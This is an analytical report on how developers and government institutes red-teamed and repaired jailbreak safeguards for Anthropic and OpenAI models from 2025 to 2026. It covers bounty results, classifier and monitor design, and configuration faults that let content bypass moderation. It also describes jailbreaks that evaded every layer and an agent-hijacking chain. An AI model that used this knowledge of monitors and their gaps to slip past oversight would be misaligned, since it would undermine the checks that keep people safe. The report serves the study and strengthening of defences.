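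Anthropic also estimated how much partial success at jailbreaking would help someone carry out a 50-step scientific process. It assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from the model and 50% of the time with half the detail. Its best participant had got full answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports, so the hypothetical attacker gets full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. In a typical run, the attacker gets half the detail on 20 steps, each 1.9 times less likely to succeed than with full help. This reduces the chance of finishing the process by a factor of 1.9^20, or several hundred thousand.

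As with a 50-turn cyberattack, the effect is this large only if the attacker gets a single try at each step. Anthropic calls the model illustrative and accepts that non-experts could recover from some errors.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of effort. On the third day it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

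Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four results universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the method for some other questions. The other two didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

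Anthropic had reason to rate the borderline result lower, since an attacker who must already know part of the answer gains less from the model. Still, all four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, and someone who wanted those answers wouldn't care whether the method met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
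| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four |
| Judged universal | None | One, plus one borderline |

The systems also differed. The bounty tested the prototype, which used very strict classifiers that Anthropic had built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Anthropic later built new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that takes less compute to run. It also expanded the rules on harmless content and reset the thresholds. The 4.4% and 0.38-point figures come from these later classifiers. The demonstration probably used them or similar ones, since it covered the same subject, but Anthropic's account doesn't identify the exact build.

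Conditions in the demonstration favoured the attackers. The grader gave them feedback that a real criminal would have to get by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have responded to the attacks it saw. The grader made mistakes too, refusing to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short, and estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results.

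### How far a clean record carries

The second system may have done worse than the first because Anthropic had loosened the filter to make it usable. But the participants, questions and feedback also changed, and luck could account for much of the difference. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random once every 3,700 hours on average, a round of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

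In the bounty, 183 people spent thousands of hours attacking one very strict build under one scoring rule. The result shows that the prototype was hard to break, because a weak filter would probably not have lasted two months with money on offer. It doesn't show how long a different build would last, or how the same build would do against better attackers. Even a small change in the length of a test can also change the result. If Anthropic had planned five days for the demonstration instead of seven, it would have reported no successes.

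Attackers also differ in how much they can achieve in an hour. Davies said his specialists at AISI had broken every model they had tried. One took them about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. He credits most such gains to the developers' work on safeguards rather than to the models' greater ability. Seven hours is a large improvement for the defender, but it's far less than the thousands of hours a bounty can collect from a mixed group of attackers.

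After a patch, the count of testing hours starts again from zero, because testers spent the earlier hours on the old build. If the change is small, the earlier results may still be informative, but an outsider usually can't tell how small it was.

Later accounts can also conflate separate rounds of testing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the successor system, mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. According to the company's 2025 account, bounty participants found none, and the jailbreak came from the public demonstration.

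### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026, and its researchers presented it that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Work on it began with more attacks on the 2025 design, this time in a version guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions, and Anthropic called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found 13 high-risk attacks. Four worked on all eight questions, and by the participants' own count, each of those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

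Part of the weakness came from judging prompts and answers separately. An instruction to heat a mixture gently for an hour could belong to a recipe or to something dangerous, and the old output classifier was not given the question that would distinguish them. The new "exchange" classifier checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. High-risk attacks were about half as frequent per attempt against this version, but it needed 50% more computing than the separate classifiers.

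Anthropic offset the added compute by checking in two stages, as OpenAI does, but its first classifier, which uses little compute, looks for suspicious exchanges rather than a particular topic. Because a first-stage flag doesn't itself trigger a refusal, this classifier can use a low threshold for flagging without annoying users.

In the final build, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that works on the numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and smooths the total over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. For the roughly 5.5% of traffic that goes to the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

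final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic reports these results for the four builds:

| Build | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Worked on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
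|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the classifiers of early 2025 to 0.05% with the final build. The final build refuses about a third less often than the newer build with separate classifiers, but slightly more often than the two builds before it.

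Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final build. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls this its most robust system so far, but the evidence for that ranking is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that the build saves computing. If the final build were only as robust as the two-stage build before it, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one high-risk attack about 48% of the time. If it were only as robust as the separate classifiers, that would happen about 12% of the time. The builds also guarded different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top prize to $35,000 between the earlier and later rounds.

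The bounty's 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage build. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same build, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore partly reflected who was attacking and what tools they had.

The attacks that got past the 2025 design often reduced the model's performance, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Anthropic warned in its paper that attackers could probably find methods with a smaller loss, and later results from Zhu and colleagues support this.

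In February 2026, the month after Anthropic published the successor, AISI reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

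## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: outside testers and repairs in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 through repeated rounds of attacks by outside testers, followed by repairs. ChatGPT agent, released in July, can browse websites, run code and read files from a user's connected accounts. GPT-5 was released in August. OpenAI had no definite evidence that either could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it decided to treat both as if they could and built layers of safeguards against biological misuse.

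The stack had the same main layers as the later cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5, but its two-tier monitor checked for biology content instead of cybersecurity content. The monitor scanned the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that refusal training alone produced a safe response to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts from biosafety experts. The monitor's first tier caught 96.0% of biology content, and its second tier caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately hard set. That set included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the score is partly a test of old repairs. Because OpenAI mixed these jailbreaks with borderline cases and reports a single figure, it's unclear how many of the old jailbreaks still worked.

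### ChatGPT agent

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a pre-release version through its web interface. They made 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe, and 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it patched each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures could be from zero to 16.

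FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which made the monitor a potential single point of failure.

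AISI had deeper access and found more. It began with o3, an older OpenAI model, and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks, all of which later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. Developers therefore have to rerun old jailbreaks on each new model. AISI used biology queries that OpenAI supplied, so "universal" here refers to that list. By the time OpenAI published the card, it had patched all seven attacks and promised to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

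The American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. This would be a hijacking rather than a jailbreak, since the user is the victim. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for taking over an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

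OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The fix was probably this fast because part of the chain consisted of ordinary software flaws. Closing those would break the chain, but the technique for taking over the agent might still work when combined with another flaw. OpenAI doesn't specify which parts it fixed.

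### GPT-5

GPT-5 used the same monitor models as ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI didn't test them again, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July scores. The new evidence comes from people who attacked GPT-5's reasoning version. The table compares their results with those for ChatGPT agent.

| Product | Tester | Reported | What stopped the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 biosafety experts | 16 submissions above the risk threshold | OpenAI patched them or ruled the content allowed |
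| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI, 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities | At least one remaining layer |
| ChatGPT agent | AISI, four rounds | 7 universal attacks | Nothing until OpenAI patched them |
| GPT-5 | 19 biologists, about 380 hours | 46 potential jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful detail | The monitor would have blocked those 3 |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan's participants | 277 jailbreak reports | The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 that OpenAI checked |
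| GPT-5 | FAR.AI, 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible full bypass | Remaining layers, or poor output in the case of the full bypass |
| GPT-5 | AISI | Multiple jailbreaks of the model | The monitor flagged their output, but one jailbreak evaded every layer |

The 19 biologists worked for ten days through the API, the interface that software developers use, and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. Each report took them about eight hours. OpenAI wrote that the monitor "would have" blocked the three serious cases, which suggests that the company ran the conversations through the monitor afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a live block, because a blocked attacker could revise the attempt and try again.

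Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts, which led to 277 reports (about 1%). OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds of jailbreak and checked ten examples of each. The monitor would have let two of these examples through, which OpenAI attributed to grading mistakes. The monitor did well overall, but ten examples are too few to show that it reliably catches any single kind of jailbreak. If it missed a quarter of the conversations that used one kind, it would still catch all ten examples about 6% of the time.

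FAR.AI found no jailbreak that got past every layer and produced high-quality answers. When OpenAI published the card, it was still working on some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had reported, and it planned to strengthen the system after release.

AISI's jailbreaks got past GPT-5's refusal training without making the model less capable, so the monitor was the main remaining obstacle for a user with a jailbreak. One of AISI's jailbreaks also evaded the monitor. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this jailbreak "is being patched", so the repair was unfinished when GPT-5 came out.

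OpenAI argues that a real attacker would have triggered numerous flags while developing that jailbreak and would eventually have lost their account. There is some evidence that the enforcement system works. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through the system, which queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. But these red-teamers were still searching for jailbreaks. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from its inventor can skip the failed attempts, and may never raise a flag if the jailbreak evades the monitor.

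### Whether the finders checked the repairs

AISI did test OpenAI's safeguards again after repairs. OpenAI describes a cycle, starting in May, in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked the strengthened version. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in total, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain classifiers. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve the monitor and measure how well it resisted them.

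OpenAI reports that AISI found the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of flags. This is the best evidence that the repairs worked, because it comes from testers who kept attacking the system as it changed.

It is a judgement on the system as a whole, though. OpenAI and AISI haven't published which of the seven ChatGPT agent attacks AISI reran, how many variants it tried or how often they succeeded. In its post five weeks after the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also didn't report whether it had finished patching the jailbreak that evaded every layer. AISI may well have confirmed that repair privately.

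The institutes' own statements add little detail. AISI wrote that the work had required in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the same posts. Both institutes would probably have objected if OpenAI had badly misdescribed their work, so their statements lend its account some support, but they don't independently confirm any particular fix.

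OpenAI's list of possible steps for handling jailbreaks reported after release also doesn't include sending the repaired system back to whoever found the jailbreak. The listed steps are for its repair team to reproduce the jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch the automated systems, update the policy and tests, and decide whether to retrain the model.

The number of repaired jailbreaks is also a poor guide to how many remain. OpenAI doesn't report how often different testers found the same ones, which would help in estimating this. If FAR.AI, AISI and Gray Swan's participants had kept rediscovering a small set of attacks, that would suggest few easy ones were left, but if each had found different attacks, there would probably be many more.

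### How access helps a tester check a repair

When an old attack fails against a patched system, the tester has to work out whether the patch stopped it or it failed by chance. CAISI's chain worked about half the time. Against an unrepaired system, five independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so five failures would be fairly good evidence of a repair. For a jailbreak that works on one attempt in 20, a tester would need 59 straight failures before the chance of seeing that many on an unrepaired system fell below 5%.

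Switching off the other safeguards can make a repair much quicker to test. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which had certain guardrails removed, and disabled selected safeguards on request. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the refusal training 10% of the time, and the monitor misses half of the attempts that reach it. The jailbreak then succeeds on 5% of attempts. If OpenAI says it has repaired the monitor, 20 failed attempts on the full system are weak evidence, because all 20 would fail 36% of the time without any repair. With the refusal training removed, every attempt reaches the monitor, and an unrepaired monitor would catch all 20 in only about one in a million such tests.

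A layer can pass such a test and still fail in the product. AISI found configuration faults that could let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, and a better classifier doesn't help if the material never reaches it. OpenAI found AISI's end-to-end tests of the product especially useful for this reason, and changed the product's configuration in response.

The monitor's written reasoning gives a reason why it blocked something. If an old attack now fails and the reasoning correctly identifies the dangerous help the user wanted, the repair will probably also stop close variants. If the reasoning instead cites an odd phrase unrelated to the danger, the tester can remove the phrase and try again. Reasoning models don't always give the real cause of their decisions, so the tester should check the explanation by trying variants of the attack.

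A tester who knows the monitor's design knows which variants to try. For example, improving only the second tier can't stop an attack that the first tier fails to recognise as biology. OpenAI also showed AISI its internal policy on biological misuse. Without the policy, a tester might report that a patch had failed when OpenAI meant to allow the answer. From OpenAI's description, its own experts may have had this problem with some of the 16 high-scoring submissions.

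OpenAI also turned off account bans for AISI. In the Gray Swan campaign, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average. A tester whose account is banned after a few blocks can't make the dozens of attempts that a reliable retest needs, and may mistake the ban for a fix.

The testers received new builds quickly enough to see the effects of individual changes. When a developer sends one build after three months, with a new model, a new policy and a retrained classifier, it is harder to tell why an old attack fails. OpenAI also made custom configurations for AISI based on AISI's findings. A custom build may differ from the one customers use, so someone still has to repeat the test on the released product.

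OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have this access, and that AISI could therefore find failures that would be much harder for attackers to reach. This matters when estimating how likely an attack is. But the extra access helps when checking a repair, because the tester wants to know whether the weakness still exists at all.

### How long experts need

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives four comparisons of these times but doesn't name the systems, so none of the times can be matched to ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

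| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | More than 7 hours (newer) |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

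The third row matches the figures Davies gave in his talk. He called time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on what the testers already know. In the first row, the ten minutes went into finding and applying a publicly known attack, which worked on 98% of requests. The seven hours went into developing a new attack, which worked on 89%. The experts could presumably have reused the new attack in minutes until the developer patched it. The success rates measure only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

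The 30-fold difference in the third row is harder to explain by luck or the testers' knowledge, because the same team attacked the same model. OpenAI's design could produce such a gap. If OpenAI improved its biology monitor enough to raise the five hours to 50, getting help with fraud would still take ten minutes, because the first tier would find no biology in the request and would not pass it to the improved second tier. Retraining the model to refuse biology requests might also affect how it handles fraud requests, but the developer would have to test for that separately.

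Some repairs help prevent misuse in several subjects. For example, if a configuration fault lets text bypass every monitor, fixing it closes that route for fraud as well as biology. A published fix is therefore much more informative if the developer says which layer it changed.

More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. UK AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a disguised request that its weaker monitor can't. Like Davies, AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to developers' effort.

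Developers have good reasons to put that effort into biology first. The possible harm is extreme, and AISI notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without disrupting legitimate work. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to make its biology monitor sensitive. On the hard test set, about 35% of what the second tier flagged was content it should have allowed. A cyber monitor with a similar error rate could interrupt a lot of ordinary programming.

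Protection can also be uneven within a single subject. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak, even though the same safeguards stopped other requests in that category. Safeguards that pass a retest on one list of biology questions may therefore fail on a different list.

Developers can't make this kind of repair to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can switch off the monitors and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that users have already downloaded.

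## GPT-5.5: the repair that UK testers could not verify

OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers, so it can change the safeguards whenever someone breaks them. It changed them several times before releasing the model on 23 April 2026, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak that worked on cyber requests. AISI tried to check the repaired safeguards but could not, because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI released the model without the check, and its system card describes these events in four sentences.

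### What a jailbreak would unlock

GPT-5.5 scored higher than any model AISI had tested on short, self-contained hacking tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to the card, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports on AISI's post, gives two in ten. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group, completed it in three of ten, but with ten attempts each, these differences mean little.

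The simulated network had no active defenders to respond to actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once it had access. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

OpenAI rates GPT-5.5's cyber capability as High. The next level, Critical, would require it to produce working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model produced no working exploit of critical severity against the hardened software it was given. A jailbroken GPT-5.5 would therefore mainly threaten organisations with weak security.

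### The safeguards around the model

OpenAI protects GPT-5.5 with refusal training, a two-tier monitor, account enforcement and a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

GPT-5.5's refusal training may have been weaker than its predecessor's. On OpenAI's difficult cyber cases from real use, GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% for policy compliance, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so the error rate doubled. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 95.2%. The cases include both harmless and forbidden requests, so some of the new errors may be wrongful refusals. But OpenAI had been training the model to make fewer unnecessary refusals, so an increase in forbidden help is at least as plausible. OpenAI gives no breakdown, number of cases or explanation for the drop.

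OpenAI also ran a general jailbreak test, in which an attacker adapts over several turns. Thezvi reads its chart as a slight decline from GPT-5.4. Neither test covered AISI's jailbreak, but both suggest that OpenAI was relying on the outer layers to make up for a model that was no better at refusing.

Besides blocking plainly malicious requests, the reasoning monitor now had to stop ordinary users from using the model to run large-scale agentic searches for software flaws or to combine several flaws into one working attack. OpenAI chose these two uses because its capability tests suggested that they could help attackers the most. Security professionals do both legitimately, so the monitor had to block requests from ordinary users that would be acceptable from a professional.

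Short of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI may watch it more closely, block it more strictly, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or remove some cyber capabilities. Two people with ordinary accounts can therefore get different treatment depending on their recent activity.

Under Trusted Access for Cyber, the model's responses also depend on the user's level of access. Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) set out three levels. In its example, a user asks for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 refuses, but a vetted user gets the program. If the vetted user then asks the model to run the attack on a live system, it offers safer ways to check for the flaw instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group of defenders, carries out the attack.

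Anyone testing the safeguards needs to know their level of access, because the same answer could be a serious failure on a default account and intended behavior on a vetted one.

### Six hours of expert work

AISI's jailbreak worked on all of OpenAI's malicious cyber queries, including in multi-turn agentic settings. These are the settings where a capable agent would help an attacker most and where OpenAI had added its new restrictions.

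The jailbreak took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop, less than a working day. That is still fairly good for a cyber safeguard, since Davies gave a time of about seven hours for a well-defended biology system, and developers usually put most of their effort into biology.

OpenAI leaves out details that would help readers judge how serious the finding was. It doesn't report how many attempts each query took, so its description would fit a jailbreak that worked on nearly every attempt or one that worked on each query once in 50 tries. Calling the answers "violative content" is a judgement about policy, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they would have worked in a real attack.

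OpenAI doesn't report whether AISI could again work without account bans and read the monitor's reasoning, as it could in 2025. If so, an outsider would probably have needed longer than six hours.

### The version AISI received

OpenAI doesn't identify the layers it changed after AISI reported the jailbreak. It says AISI couldn't verify the repair because of "a configuration issue in the version provided", but doesn't explain the issue.

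Such an issue can ruin a test. If, hypothetically, the version AISI received had the monitor switched off, the old jailbreak might have worked even though the repair was sound. A far stricter threshold than the public version's might have blocked the jailbreak even if the repair was useless. Testing from an account with vetted access would also have confused the results. AISI's inability to verify the repair is therefore not evidence that the repair failed.

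It does show that OpenAI could send out a misconfigured version at an important moment, even though AISI had already found configuration faults in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025.

OpenAI places the issue in "the version provided", which most naturally means the version it gave AISI. OpenAI supplied that version, so its wording is a better guide than The Decoder's, which places the issue in the "deployed version". A fault in the deployed version would be much more serious than one limited to the test copy, because the public might have been using the faulty safeguards. There is no good evidence that the same fault reached customers.

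OpenAI gives no dates for the discovery, the updates or the attempted check, so outsiders can't tell how long AISI had the faulty version or whether there was time to replace it before the launch. OpenAI updated the card on 24 April to describe its safeguards for software developers, but left the passage about AISI unchanged. Its 7 May post on trusted access doesn't mention a retest either. No AISI retest has been widely reported since then, though AISI may have done one privately or published one that got little attention.

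### What the other red-teaming showed

Outside experts also attacked the cyber safeguards, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI reports in the card that the final launch configuration blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak they found.

This result makes a major fault in the public launch configuration less likely, because some of those jailbreaks would probably have worked if its monitor had been switched off altogether. A smaller fault could still have gone unnoticed.

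But the claim covers only jailbreaks "from these campaigns", and AISI's work was separate. One of the outside experts may have found the same method independently, but OpenAI doesn't report any overlap. OpenAI also doesn't report running AISI's jailbreak on the launch configuration. It very likely did run it, since it had used AISI's earlier jailbreaks to measure improvements in its 2025 monitor. But without a published result, outsiders can't judge how thorough the test was.

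OpenAI also used the campaigns to improve the safeguards before it reported the final result. Suppose the experts found 20 serious jailbreaks and OpenAI adjusted its policies until the system blocked all 20. A final score of 20 out of 20 would then be guaranteed. It would show that OpenAI had dealt with those jailbreaks, but it would be much weaker evidence that the system could block one OpenAI hadn't used in the adjustments. OpenAI doesn't publish the real number of serious jailbreaks, or how many reports it left out because it couldn't verify them or judged them less severe.

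It is also not entirely clear which product the "final launch configuration" refers to. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on 23 April and opened the API the next day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) said the API would need "different safeguards".

On the API, one customer may run an app for thousands of people, so banning that customer would cut them all off. OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier to each end user so that it can act against one person. It also works with some high-volume customers to keep flagged content for investigation or to share information about threats. These measures help after a system detects misuse, but they don't show whether AISI's jailbreak would get past the API's monitor. OpenAI doesn't report whether it also blocked the outside experts' jailbreaks on the API.

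### Three possible states of the repair

When GPT-5.5 launched, AISI's jailbreak may have been fully fixed, blocked only in the form AISI had reported, or still working. A retest on the launch configuration could have shown which was true.

| State of the repair | The reported jailbreak | Reworked versions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Fails | Fail |
| Closed only in its reported form | Fails | Some work |
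| Still open | Works | Probably work |

AISI would first need to confirm that the jailbreak still worked against the old safeguards. Otherwise, a mistake in the test setup could look like a successful repair. AISI would then run the same jailbreak on the launch configuration through an ordinary user's account, trying each original query several times in both chat and agentic tasks.

If the jailbreak kept failing, AISI would try to rework it. This takes more judgement, since nobody can test every variant. If one in ten variants still worked and AISI picked variants at random, it would need 29 failures in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. Skilled testers would do better than random by starting with the variants most likely to get past the new defences.

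AISI could also compare the time its experts spend attacking the repaired safeguards with the original six hours. If they could rework the jailbreak in one hour, the repair would delay a similar attacker very little. If they spent 60 hours without success, the safeguards would have improved a great deal, even though another jailbreak might exist.

Of the three states, "still open" is probably the least likely. OpenAI knew about the jailbreak, made several updates in response, and could have checked for itself whether the reported version still worked. Choosing between the other two is much harder, because developers often block a particular attack without removing the weakness it exploits, and OpenAI has published nothing about tests on variants of this jailbreak.

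Thezvi argues that even a real fix may have added little protection. If AISI could break the safeguards in six hours, he writes, someone equally skilled could probably break the repaired version in "modestly more" time. He is right to expect other jailbreaks, since AISI's experts have broken every system they have tried, but "modestly" is a guess. By OpenAI's account, repeated repairs to its biology safeguards in 2025 forced AISI to use more sophisticated attacks, which also set off many more flags. The GPT-5.5 updates may have had a similar effect, or they may have stopped only the easiest attack. FAR.AI later included GPT-5.5 in its comparison of models, but it used its own attacks, so its result can't show whether the updates stopped AISI's.

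### Whether OpenAI should have waited

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the evidence and found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Its decision is defensible because GPT-5.5 hadn't reached the Critical level, the outside experts' jailbreaks no longer worked, and an attacker who got past the monitor could still lose their account.

A long attack would give OpenAI some time to notice. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at its simulated networks. At the API's launch prices, that many tokens would cost between $500 (all input) and $3,000 (all output) before discounts. With a success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need ten attempts on average. A criminal group could afford that, but the attempts would leave a lot of suspicious traffic for OpenAI to find.

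Account enforcement is a weaker backup than it appears, because a jailbreak that evades the monitor may also keep the account below the threshold for review. OpenAI says it uses a variety of signals, so it would probably still detect some attackers, but it doesn't report whether AISI's jailbreak triggered any of those signals.

OpenAI also argues that the release would help defenders. It expects strong cyber capabilities to spread widely in any case, and wants people who maintain software to have them early. Stricter safeguards would delay some of this defensive work. OpenAI consulted advisers on its Cyber Frontier Risk Council about legitimate security work, and they said that many kinds of authorised research should remain available. OpenAI admitted that some users might find the new classifiers "annoying initially" and planned to tune them over time.

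The benefit to defenders is a good reason to offer GPT-5.5 to vetted security teams. It is a weaker reason to release it to everyone before AISI could check the repair, because OpenAI already had a scheme for giving vetted users more access. A wider release also helps the many small software developers who would never apply to such a scheme. But waiting for AISI would have deprived them of that help only until the check was done, which might not have taken long if AISI just needed a correctly configured version.

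Shakeel Hashim made the main public criticism the day after the launch. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), he wrote that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection. But he objected that "a private company grading its own homework" could make the final decision, with no obligation to listen to AISI. He added that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

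Hashim is right about the evidence. OpenAI's statement about the other campaigns can't replace a check of AISI's jailbreak, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in launching. His conclusion that no developer should decide on its own release needs a further argument, because someone would still have to choose a standard. If the standard required that experts fail to find any universal jailbreak, AISI's record suggests that developers could release almost nothing. Requiring developers to show an outside tester that a known jailbreak no longer works would be far less demanding.

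Even that narrower rule would require a choice about how long to delay a launch. AISI might find a new variant on every retest, and each repair could need another check. A fixed retesting period would limit the delay, but the developer might then launch with a known weakness. OpenAI hadn't faced that choice with GPT-5.5, because AISI hadn't yet completed one valid check of the final safeguards.

AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic made the better decision. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped its extra caution, since a similarly capable model was already public, but the finding could equally mean that OpenAI should have been more careful. The answer depends on how well GPT-5.5's safeguards worked after the repair, which AISI had been unable to test.

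## Claude Fable 5: a dispute over how serious a jailbreak was

OpenAI never disputed that AISI had found a real jailbreak in GPT-5.5. Seven weeks after GPT-5.5 launched, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had got anything dangerous out of the model. The government's order took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days.

### From launch to suspension

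Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the best human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from ordinary customers.

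In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. It says its own teams, the US government, AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's later test didn't find one either. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find lesser jailbreaks.

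On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to other countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm.

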